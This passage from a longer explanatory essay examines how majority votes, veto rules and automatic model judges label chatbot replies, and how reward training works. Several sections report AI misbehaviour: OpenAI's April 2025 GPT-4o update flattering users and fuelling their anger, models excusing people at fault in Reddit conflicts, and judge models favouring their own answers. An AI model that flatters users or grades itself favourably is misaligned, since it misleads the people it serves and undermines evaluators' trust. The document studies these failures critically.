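A developer can also keep an ordinary panel and change how many votes a decision requires. The effect of a supermajority rule depends on whether it applies to rejecting or accepting a reply. If a large majority must reject a reply before it fails, as in a strict reading of ABC-Eval's standard, minorities have even less influence than under a simple majority. They have more influence if a large majority must accept a reply before it passes, and if acceptance must be unanimous, a single objection is enough to fail it.

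More mistaken objections will also get through. Suppose each annotator has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless reply through carelessness or misunderstanding. The table compares several rules. For the demeaning reply, it counts only genuine objections.

| Objections needed to reject a reply | Demeaning reply rejected | Harmless reply rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 (simple majority) | 6% | 0.1% |
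| 2 of 5 | 26% | 2% |
| 1 of 5 (veto) | 67% | 23% |
| 4 of 30 | 88% | 6% |

The veto's advantage over the majority vote shrinks if demeaning replies are rare. If 10 replies in 1,000 are demeaning, a veto panel of five catches about 7 of them and rejects about 224 harmless ones. Requiring 4 objections from 30 people catches about 9 and rejects about 60 harmless ones, but takes six times as many annotators. A developer could send the rejected replies to a second panel, which costs more but avoids discarding them just because one person objected.

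Oesterling and colleagues suggest giving groups something like a veto. Their programs learn each group's rules for what is unsafe, and a developer can add an underrepresented group's rules to the majority's. The flat-Earth reply would then fail if only the millennials objected. This guards against one person's mistake better than a one-person veto does, but each added group adds another chance of a false alarm.

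The veto also works in only one direction, since the added rules can change a reply's label to unsafe but never to safe. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos cite research showing that automatic toxicity detectors disproportionately flag African American speech. If most annotators mistake a friendly phrase in that dialect for abuse, its speakers can't use a veto to get the phrase accepted, but a jury on which they held the majority could accept it.

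### The case for majority voting

Even with these remedies available, a majority vote has the advantage of being easy to check. Anyone with the individual votes can recount them, without trusting a model's prediction of what an absent juror would have said or a developer's view of who belongs on the jury.

Using a small panel of raters also takes less time. In DICES, the median time for a rating was two minutes. At that pace, the 36,400 ratings would take about 1,200 hours, whereas five raters could cover the same 350 conversations in about 58 hours combined. The researchers wouldn't need to ask the raters about their ethnicity or sexual orientation.

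A small group can't easily control a majority label. Rules that make it easier for a minority with a grievance to block a reply also make it easier for an organized campaign to do so. The table's last column assumed that 5% of annotators object by mistake, but the arithmetic is the same if they object on purpose. If that 5% tried to block every reply that mentions contraception, they would block 0.1% of those replies under a simple majority and 23% under a veto.

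Finally, some dissent is error. Aroyo and colleagues removed 15% of their raters from the set of 350 conversations, including people who rushed and people who gave every conversation the same label. They acknowledge that they can't yet reliably separate sincere differences from noise in the remaining ratings. A majority vote suppresses both, which helps when most of the dissent is noise, as it probably is when the question is whether heat stroke is harmful.

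The pattern of objections can help a developer judge what kind of dissent a reply has drawn. Suppose 20 of 100 raters reject a reply. Careless raters should be scattered across the panel and should also have rejected many harmless replies. If 16 of the 20 are among the panel's 20 Black raters, carelessness is a very unlikely explanation, and the developer has good reason to reread the reply before accepting the majority's label. Five anonymous votes can't reveal such a pattern, so even a project that plans to use majority labels would benefit from collecting 20 or more votes from identified raters on a sample of its replies.

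## Programs that judge common sense in place of people

Human labels are expensive, and most budgets don't cover panels of 20 or more people. In the study by Finch, Paek and Choi, labelling one conversation for one behaviour cost $0.29 to $1.96 with a person, depending on the behaviour, and about two cents with ChatGPT-3.5. At those prices, labelling 400 conversations for all nine behaviours in the study would cost about $2,340 with one annotator per reply and $72 with ChatGPT-3.5. *MEDAL* covers almost 36,000 conversations, and having people check them for common sense alone would cost about $33,000 at ABC-Eval's rate.

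Researchers have therefore built automatic judges, programs that label replies in place of annotators.

### Comparing a reply with everyday knowledge

In 2021 Zhou and colleagues proposed what they describe as the first automatic score for common sense in chatbot replies. It relied partly on ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. If a user wants a doctor and the chatbot mentions a specialist, the reply gets credit because ConceptNet lists a specialist as a type of doctor. The researchers trained a small network to predict human ratings from these links and a language model's estimate of how plausible the reply was. The network's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings. Counting related words can't be enough, since a nonsensical reply can contain them too.

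Ghazarian, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ACCENT*, compared events instead of words. Their program works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the reply and the turn before it, and extracts pairs of events with the relation between them. It looks for 12 relations, such as what a person needs in order to do something.
2. A second model, COMET, which learned from a database of everyday causes and effects, takes the first event and the relation and generates ten likely second events.
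3. The program measures how similar the reply's own second event is to each of COMET's ten, and keeps the highest similarity.
4. It averages the results for all the pairs it found in the reply.

In symbols, the score for one pair is

score = max cos(*e*(*t*), *e*(*t*ᵢ)), taken over the ten events *t*ᵢ from COMET

where *t* is the second event in the reply, *e* turns an event into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and cos measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction.

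Suppose a chatbot says it likes to paint and needs an oxygen mask. COMET might predict that someone who likes to paint needs a paintbrush. An oxygen mask is unlike a paintbrush, so the reply gets a low score. The table shows three real examples, with the human ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| First event | Second event | Human score | ACCENT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is ready for the marathon | They run a half marathon | 0.80 | 0.61 |
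| Someone hates vegetables | They are healthy | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Someone has an accident | The other speaker wants to call it the most beautiful thing | 0.27 | 0.23 |

ACCENT's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with the human ratings across 100 test replies, and about 0.22 across another 100 from conversations between people and chatbots. A single annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the average of the other annotators' ratings, so the program predicted human ratings much less accurately than one more person would have. When people extracted the events by hand, the program's correlation on the first set rose to 0.42, which suggests that many of its mistakes came from the extraction step.

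ACCENT also gives higher scores to what is typical, which isn't quite the same as what makes sense. For example, someone who spray-paints cars needs a mask, but may score badly for saying so. If the program finds no pair of events in a reply, it gives a default score of 0.5, which could easily happen with "Heat stroke is good, isn't it?"

### Asking a language model for a verdict

Finch, Paek and Choi took a simpler approach. They gave ChatGPT-3.5 the conversation so far, the next reply and the definition based on what "a vast majority of people" would think, then asked for its reasoning followed by a yes or no. They had it label one reply at a time because it tended to miss some when labeling a whole conversation. Adding the worked examples written for human annotators made its labels worse.

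On the 1,634 replies that two people had labelled, ChatGPT's F1 score for common-sense failures was 34.9%, compared with 55.6% when one person's labels were scored against the other's. ChatGPT marked 219 replies as failures, while a human annotator marked about 333. On average, about 96 of its 219 matched a given annotator's marks, so it missed roughly 70% of the failures that person had marked.

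ChatGPT's accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 81.9% agreement between people. Accuracy is misleading here because people passed 79.6% of the replies, so a program that passed every reply would have scored higher than ChatGPT. Corrected for chance, the agreement between ChatGPT and a person has a kappa of about 0.22, half the 0.44 between people.

Because ChatGPT had to give reasons, the researchers could look for the causes of its mistakes. They examined 40 disagreements with people for each of the nine behaviours. The most common problem, in 23% of cases, was what they call inexperience, meaning a lack of wisdom about human life. In the case of the trip that nobody had planned, ChatGPT passed the chatbot's good wishes as polite and friendly, and reasoned that people commonly wish each other a good trip before one is planned. Forgetting earlier parts of the conversation and stretching the definition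 each accounted for another 14%. (These shares cover all nine behaviours, so they may differ for common sense alone.)

ChatGPT's explanation contradicted its verdict in 2% of cases, so its stated reasons weren't always a reliable account of how it reached its decision.

### Letting a model define the errors

A program that checks for a fixed list of errors may miss new kinds. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* presents a method that aims to find them without a complete list. A language model summarises each conversation, focusing on signs of a problem in the chatbot's last reply. Smaller models convert the conversation and its summary into numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups conversations that seem to share a fault. If a group doesn't match a known type of error, a language model reads up to ten of its conversations and writes a name and definition for it.

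To test this, the researchers hid some of ABC-Eval's error types during training, including common-sense contradictions. The definition the model wrote for "inconsistent reasoning" covers replies that have serious logical flaws, go against most people's general understanding or make assumptions without a solid basis. These match three of the four reasons in the human definition, which also includes questions with obvious answers.

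Like the integrated taxonomy's rule, the generated definition concerns what most people understand about the world, not what they think of the reply. A correct but surprising reply, such as the one about shared birthdays, could therefore fail it.

The resemblance is still striking, but the model's prompt included three human definitions of other error types as examples of style, which may have suggested some of the wording. The system also put only 63% of the eight hidden common-sense cases in the right group, which is probably five cases. Because the experiment assumed that every conversation ended in an error, it can't show how often the system would report an error in a good reply.

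In the same study, GPT-4o often mistook common-sense contradictions for uninterpretable replies, even though it had the definitions of all the error types. People might confuse the two as well, since a sufficiently senseless reply is also hard to interpret.

### What newer judges do well

*MEDAL* tested 12 newer configurations of language models, including o3, GPT-5 and Kimi K2, on 600 conversations that language professionals had labelled. The models were about as good as people at recognising conversations without faults. But even the best models had F1 scores below 0.4 for detecting a lack of common sense, and people did significantly better.

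In one *MEDAL* conversation, a chatbot advised a user who had spilled coffee on a keyboard to remove the coffee with a spatula or a bread knife. The advice is fluent, friendly and on topic, so a judge has to picture someone scraping at a keyboard to see what is wrong. In another conversation, a chatbot recommended a bar and its cocktails to a woman celebrating her new driving licence. A human annotator gave this reply 2 out of 5 because it might seem to condone drunk driving, while GPT-4.1 gave it 5. GPT-4.1's score is defensible, since the woman could take a taxi.

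GPT-5 is from 2025, and newer models may be better judges. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of voice chatbots that can listen and talk at the same time, used Claude Opus 5 to answer narrow questions about transcripts, such as whether one speaker had granted the other's request. On a sample that five experts also labelled, Claude Opus 5 matched the experts' majority 89.3% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 matched it 85.0%.

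Programs that act as judges agree with people most when the question is specific. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), people and models graded spoken chatbots' replies against written criteria for each task, and the best model judge reached a kappa of 0.87 with the human graders. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), on conversations with coding assistants, kappa was 0.70 for how natural a conversation sounded but 0.51 for whether it was coherent as a whole. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports correlations of 0.34 and 0.35 between Claude Opus 4.5's scores and human ratings of intention and style in everyday conversation, though from only 50 samples.

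Common-sense failures are hard to write criteria for in advance. Any recent model would reliably apply the criterion "does not recommend a bread knife," but hardly anyone would think to write it before seeing the reply.

Judges are more dependable for comparing whole systems than for scoring individual conversations. The coherence judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* had a moderate kappa for individual conversations, but it agreed with people on 84.3% of the pairs of systems that people had rated significantly differently. Some errors cancel out in an average, as they do with human annotators, but a bias towards one system would not.

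### How good could a judge be?

If 70% of people would reject a reply, a program judging it can agree with at most 70% of people. Two people chosen at random would agree with each other 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A program that always gave the majority's answer would therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another, even if it understood the replies no better than they do.

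The Claude Opus 5 result needs the same caution. Its score of 89.3% is higher than the rate at which the five experts agreed with one another, 77% to 88%, but it is about what we would expect from one more expert. Suppose any two experts agree 82% of the time and their mistakes are independent. On a question with two possible answers, each expert is then right 90% of the time, and a sixth expert would match the majority of the other five about 89% of the time.

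Agreement statistics can also understate how closely a judge matches people. *ES-MemEval* (2026) tested a judge on emotional support conversations with two versions of a chatbot. The judge gave exactly the same score as people for 70% of the first version's conversations and 86.7% of the second's, but weighted kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.19. People had given the second version almost uniformly high ratings, which left little variation for the judge to predict.

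The human label may also be wrong. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) describes a case in which two people marked a chatbot's answer wrong because it differed from the reference answer. The judge marked it correct and flagged the wrong weekday in the reference. Common-sense benchmarks also contain disputed labels, so a judge that matched every label in a benchmark would repeat any mistakes in it.

### The majority without the minority

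If a program predicts that 10% of people would reject a reply when 40% would, it correctly predicts that most people would accept the reply. But a developer who relied on that prediction would have no reason to look at the reply again.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, measured this gap between the predicted and actual shares for ordinary chat models and for reasoning models that had trained on problems with checkable answers. Their five datasets covered hate speech, emotions and people's preferences between chatbot replies. The reasoning models came closer to the human split than the chat models in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, many of them uncontroversial, but in only 18% on items where between a third and a half of annotators had dissented.

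A likely explanation is that training on problems with one right answer teaches a model to look for one. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, because asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their predictions on the divided items in 70% of comparisons. On these items, asking directly what percentage of annotators would say yes nearly always worked better than asking for the likeliest label ten times and counting the answers.

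More recent findings are mixed. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research in which the spread of models' labels partly matched human disagreement, to a degree that varied by model. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models hesitated over the same kinds of question as people did. Most disagreements between a model and an individual annotator occurred when the model answered "hard to say" and the person took a side. A developer could at least use that kind of hesitation to choose which replies to show to people.

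### Judges that prefer their own answers

If a model judges its own answers against others and picks its own 70% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a simple win rate can't show which is true.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge model gives its own medical answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outside judges did, even when the models' names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced the effect by only about 8%, so hiding them offers little protection. The judges also ranked answers from other models in their own family more favourably, by about the same amount.

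*Audio MultiChallenge* kept the models it was evaluating off the judging panel, which is sensible but may not be enough if related models remain on it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that merely behave like them.

Researchers still dispute how much of this self-preference is real favouritism. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that about 90% of measured self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty on hard questions. If that is right, much of the apparent bias is poor judgement, and replacing a judge with one that is just as uncertain on those questions won't help much.

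### Shared blind spots

Even an impartial judging program can pass a chatbot's mistakes because it would have made them itself. Any of the models that told Wunderlich to walk to the car wash might have approved the same advice from another chatbot.

Suppose a program judges two chatbots that each give 1,000 replies, 100 of them senseless. The program never rejects a good reply. It misses 80 of the first chatbot's failures, because it tends to make the same mistakes as that chatbot, but only 30 of the second's. It therefore reports 20 failures for the first and 70 for the second, although the two are equally bad. Its verdicts on the first chatbot still agree with the correct ones 92% of the time, so a high overall agreement rate wouldn't reveal the problem.

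*MEDAL* has a similar problem in its own test. Researchers chose many of the conversations because GPT-4.1 had found faults in them, so failures that GPT-4.1 can't detect are probably underrepresented. Language models also played the users, and they rarely complained about a chatbot's mistakes. A real user's question, such as "Why would I use a bread knife?", would have helped the judge notice the mistake.

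A model can sometimes catch a mistake when judging a reply that it would miss when writing one. The models that Wu and colleagues tested often had the knowledge they failed to use, and asking them directly whether a reply makes sense may get them to use it.

A second judge can also catch some of the first one's mistakes. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations and checked the results with Gemini 2.5 and three trained human raters. The human raters are the more important check because models from different companies can miss the same problems.

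People should read some of the replies that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. In the ABC-Eval data, a human annotator had marked about 17% of the replies that ChatGPT passed as failures, and rereading only the flagged replies would have uncovered none of these.

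## Training chatbots on majority judgements

A program that predicts which replies people will reject can grade a finished chatbot or help decide what a chatbot says. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google chatbot that used crowd workers' votes for the second purpose.

### How LaMDA used crowd votes

Crowd workers held 6,400 conversations with the system. Five other workers then judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Google had measured the first two qualities in Meena. A reply counted as sensible if at least three of the five answered "yes", so a "maybe" counted the same as a "no".

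For safety, workers held another 8,000 conversations, in some of which they deliberately tried to provoke a harmful reply. Three other workers checked each reply against a list of safety objectives. A reply counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of the three found no violation.

The researchers trained LaMDA to predict these majority labels as well as to write replies. In a conversation, the system then worked in four steps:

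1. LaMDA generated several candidate replies.
2. It predicted how likely the crowd was to call each one safe, sensible, specific and interesting.
3. It dropped any candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold.
4. It ranked the remaining candidates and sent the one with the highest score.

The score for a candidate was

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where P is the predicted probability of each label.

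A low safety prediction removes a candidate, but a low sensibleness prediction only reduces its score. If "I don't know" has a 95% chance of counting as sensible, 5% as specific and 1% as interesting, it scores 2.91. A livelier reply with chances of 75%, 75% and 40% scores 3.40 and ranks higher, although it has a one-in-four chance of making no sense. Ranking by sensibleness alone would have picked "I don't know" and produced something like GenericBot.

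The researchers also used the predictions to score 2.5 million turns of existing conversation, kept 800,000 that scored well, and trained LaMDA to write replies like them. The table shows the percentage of the largest model's replies that received each label.

| Label | Before training on votes | After training on votes | Finished LaMDA, which could also look facts up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
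| Specific | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interesting | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safe | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |

Training LaMDA on the votes improved its safety more than increasing its size did, even though the labelled data amounted to less than 0.001% of the text it had learned from. Before this training, a model almost 70 times as large as the smallest scored only about three points higher on safety.

Crowd workers also supplied the final scores, under the same voting rules. The gains therefore show that LaMDA learned to write replies that such workers approve of, and those replies are only as good as the workers' judgement. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the workers, that the safety objectives suited American society, and that they didn't study patterns of disagreement.

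Disagreement matters because the program learns from the outcome of each vote. Panels of three would reject the "remarkably articulate" reference only about 10% of the time. A program that learned from thousands of such labels would estimate that similar replies were 90% likely to be safe, so most would pass unless the threshold was very strict.

The workers also voted on which claims were common knowledge. If three workers all said they knew a claim to be true, the researchers treated it as common knowledge and did not require it to be checked. Requiring unanimity is sensible, but three people are very few. If 60% of the public wrongly believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, all three members of a random panel will agree that it is about 22% of the time (0.6³).

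LaMDA's common sense was still inconsistent. When a user asked how many giraffes a key lime pie recipe needed, it answered, "You're the chef, so I'd think you'd know best," which a generous annotator might have taken for a joke.

### From votes to rewards

Developers now more often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model on annotators' choices between pairs of replies. This model gives any reply a score, called its reward, that predicts how good people would find it.

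*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard reward model, which relies on a formula from 1952 by Bradley and Terry. If replies A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

probability that a person prefers A = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

Only the gap between the two rewards affects this probability. Suppose a user asks which season is best, and 60 of 100 annotators prefer a reply in favour of summer to one in favour of winter. The reward model learns the gap that makes these votes most likely, which is the gap at which the formula gives 60%:

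*r*(summer) − *r*(winter) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Without the penalty, the chatbot could abandon normal language for any odd string of words that happened to score well. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this problem:

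new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(reward / penalty weight)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

If the original model was equally likely to say "summer" or "winter" and the penalty weight is 1, the new odds are e^0.41, or 1.5 to 1. The chatbot then says "summer" 60% of the time, matching the annotators' 60% vote. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the chatbot says "summer" 98% of the time. The next table repeats the calculation for other votes and weights.

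| Annotators' vote | Majority's reply at weight 1 | At weight 0.5 | At weight 0.1 | At weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 90–10 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Without a penalty, even a 51–49 vote would make the chatbot give the majority's reply every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse and proposes a different penalty that would make the chatbot's replies split in the same proportion as the annotators' votes.

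The usual penalty doesn't guarantee a match even at a weight of 1, because the result also depends on the original model. If that model had produced "summer" only 10% of the time, the same training would raise this to 14%, far short of the annotators' 60%.

Whether collapse does any harm depends on the question. In Opper's poll, 71.5% of people said to drive to the car wash. A chatbot trained on those votes at a weight of 0.1 would say "drive" more than 99.9% of the time, making it more accurate than the people polled. But if 60% of annotators think the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia, the same training would make the chatbot wrong 98% of the time. If 60% prefer one season, which is a matter of taste, the chatbot would rarely give the answers of the other 40%.

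These calculations cover one question with two possible replies. A real reward model learns from many questions at once and generalizes to the rest, so its rewards won't match the vote on any single question as closely.

### What a vote leaves out

A vote also doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose a chatbot can open a chat with a joke about dieting or the weather. Sixty of 100 people find the diet joke slightly funnier, which we can count as a gain of 1 each. The other 40 find it hurtful, a loss of 3 each. The diet joke therefore produces a total gain of 60 and a total loss of 120. But the vote is still 60–40, the reward gap is still 0.41, and at a penalty weight of 0.1 the chatbot tells the diet joke 98% of the time.

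Researchers have begun to study such problems with social choice theory, which concerns how a group should turn its members' preferences into one decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward model training in these terms. It also lists other kinds of feedback that developers can use, including numerical ratings and written criticism. Ratings could show that the 40 people mind the joke more than the others enjoy it, but only if everyone uses the numbers in the same way. Someone who gives the lowest mark to every disappointing reply would have more influence than someone who reserves it for terrible ones.

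The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that each reply has one underlying level of quality and that people's choices reflect it imperfectly. That is plausible if all 100 annotators waver between two similar replies and each would pick the first about 60% of the time. But the votes would split the same way if 60 annotators would always pick the first reply and 40 would always pick the second. The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in both cases, although in the second case 40 people get a reply they would never have chosen.

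When annotators compare more than two replies, a reward model may not favour the one that most of them prefer. Suppose a user asks what to cook for guests, and 100 annotators compare three suggestions in every possible pair. Fifty-five rank curry first, then pasta, then instant noodles. The other 45 rank pasta first, then noodles, then curry. A reward model trained on these comparisons can score pasta highest, even though most annotators prefer curry.

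| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| Curry against pasta | 55–45 |
| Curry against noodles | 55–45 |
| Pasta against noodles | 100–0 |

A majority prefers curry to pasta, and a majority prefers it to noodles. But when annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry formula ranks the suggestions by their total votes. Pasta has 145 votes, curry 110 and noodles 45, so pasta gets the highest reward.

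Pasta is arguably the better suggestion, since nobody ranks it last, but it wins only because the developer included instant noodles, which nobody ranked first. Without the noodles, curry would have won 55–45. The reward for a reply can therefore depend on which bad replies happen to be in the same batch.

### Whose votes count

Early work on training chatbots with rewards relied on the judgements of a small, carefully chosen group. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them partly because they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which replies were better.

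OpenAI did this because some of the material was disturbing and it wanted people who would recognise that. But this meant that the majority view among these contractors partly reflected the researchers' opinions, much as ABC-Eval's entrance test favoured annotators who agreed with the answer key.

Once a chatbot is public, its users can vote too, by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. They far outnumber contractors, and they know what they wanted. They also have a stake in the answer, especially when the conversation is about them.

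### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

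OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, caused the sycophancy together. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably increased it further because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

A modest change in weights can reverse which reply wins, even if nobody's opinion of either reply changes. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower on clicks. If clicks have 20% of the weight, the honest reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If they have 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points.

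Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the model did well on standard tests, none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. It said it would test for sycophancy in future and block releases over it, even if users reacted well.

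OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who later examined Allan Brooks's chat logs, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had trained and released a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted. A written rule evidently does little if training rewards other behaviour and nobody tests whether the model follows the rule.

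OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. That is surely true of tone, but offering a choice of personalities wouldn't have solved the problem of sycophancy, because many users would have chosen a flattering one.

Restoring the old version didn't end sycophancy in ChatGPT either. Brooks's alleged delusions date from the following month.

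### Comparing chatbots with Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were involved in and strangers vote on who was at fault. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

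This figure is hard to interpret alone, because random guessing would give about the same result. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of eight models, used 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed and 2,000 whose writers it had cleared. Here are the results for five of the models when they had to choose one of the two verdicts.

| Model | Cleared a writer whom Reddit blamed | Blamed a writer whom Reddit cleared |
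|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 65% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 15% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% |
| Average of all eight models | 44% | 25% |

GPT-4o cleared about half of the people whom Reddit blamed but hardly ever blamed anyone whom Reddit cleared, a pattern that guessing would not produce. In one post, the writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. A Reddit user replied that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". Gemini 1.5 Flash was harsher than Reddit.

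The researchers also asked the models for direct advice, even if it was critical. GPT-4o then cleared 41% of the people whom Reddit blamed, down from 52%, and blamed 10% of those whom Reddit cleared, up from 5%. The smallest Llama model cleared 28% of the first group, down from 65%, but blamed 61% of the second, up from 21%. The request made it harsher, but its verdicts matched Reddit's no more often than before.

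All these models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Why users prefer the flattering reply

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post. The researchers had chosen four posts whose writers the forum had blamed but GPT-4o had said were not at fault. Each participant read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives.

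In the third experiment, people who chatted with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read an unflattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

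Yet people preferred the flattering replies. Across the three experiments, they rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they would be more likely to go back for similar advice. Many called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair", so asking users whether a reply was fair would be a poor way to detect flattery.

In an earlier version of the paper under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed one chatbot in the third experiment to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People may prefer flattery to a telling-off but still prefer a tactful, balanced answer to both. Nobody established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may have deserved the chatbot's support. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point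 because outsiders had already judged them.

Most users would probably vote for a flattering reply about a conflict they are in, and most onlookers would probably vote against it, so the majority judgement depends on which group the developer asks. The users know more about the conflict, but they badly want one of the answers to be true.

There is only partial evidence that actual training data reward flattery. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three public datasets of people's preferences between replies. The preferred replies offered more emotional reassurance and used more tentative language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept a user's questionable assumptions or to avoid recommending practical action. The researchers did not test whether people had preferred replies that excused bad behaviour.

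### How good a standard is Reddit?

In these studies, the forum's verdict is the top comment's verdict, which isn't quite a majority vote because people can upvote a comment for being funny as well as for being right.

The researchers also chose the 2,000 posts because the top comment on each blamed the writer, so the human rate of clearing the writer was 0% by definition. No individual Reddit user would match that rate. If 75% of readers agreed with the top comment on a typical post, a randomly chosen reader would clear the writer 25% of the time, which would be a fairer figure to compare with the models' 51%.

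The forum's voters are strangers who hear one side of a story, and they aren't a random sample of any population. Cheng, Yu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the forum clears people disproportionately often, though others have criticised it as too harsh. If it is lenient, its verdicts against the writer are more convincing. Cheng, Lee and colleagues also report that their results held up when they replaced Reddit's verdicts with those of online crowd workers. Both groups probably reflect American norms, however, and people elsewhere might judge a family quarrel about caring for a grandmother very differently.

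Researchers can test for flattery without deciding who was right. In a later version of the *Social Sycophancy* test, they describe the same conflict to a model once from each side. A model that tells both people they did nothing wrong is probably just agreeing with whoever is speaking. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project from early 2026, Alexis Wang found less of this in DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers. But a model could pass by blaming the wrong person both times, so the test can't replace a standard of good advice.

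### Voting on rules

Developers can also ask the public to vote on written rules instead of individual replies. Someone who votes on the rule "don't flatter users" isn't being flattered at the time, and may support the rule even if they would have enjoyed the flattery.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They turned the results into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. In this kind of training, a language model chooses between replies using the principles, and a reward model learns from those choices in place of many human judgements.

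About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic later added a principle on disability from this experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, so the public slightly changed the rules for a real product.

The participants fell into two groups with different opinions, and the organisers left out proposals that lacked broad agreement across both. This protects a minority better than counting all the votes together. Suppose 80% of the participants are in one group, and 95% of that group support a rule but only 30% of the smaller group do. Overall support is 82%, but the rule fails if each group has to approve it. However, the most divisive questions, such as whether a chatbot should put individual liberty or the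 common good first, tend to be left out, and somebody else has to decide how the chatbot handles them.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which didn't come from a public vote, mainly explains why the company wants Claude to act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. An explanation can cover situations that no list of rules anticipated, but it is harder to put to a vote because people may accept the conclusion and reject the reasoning.

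### What OpenAI asked the public

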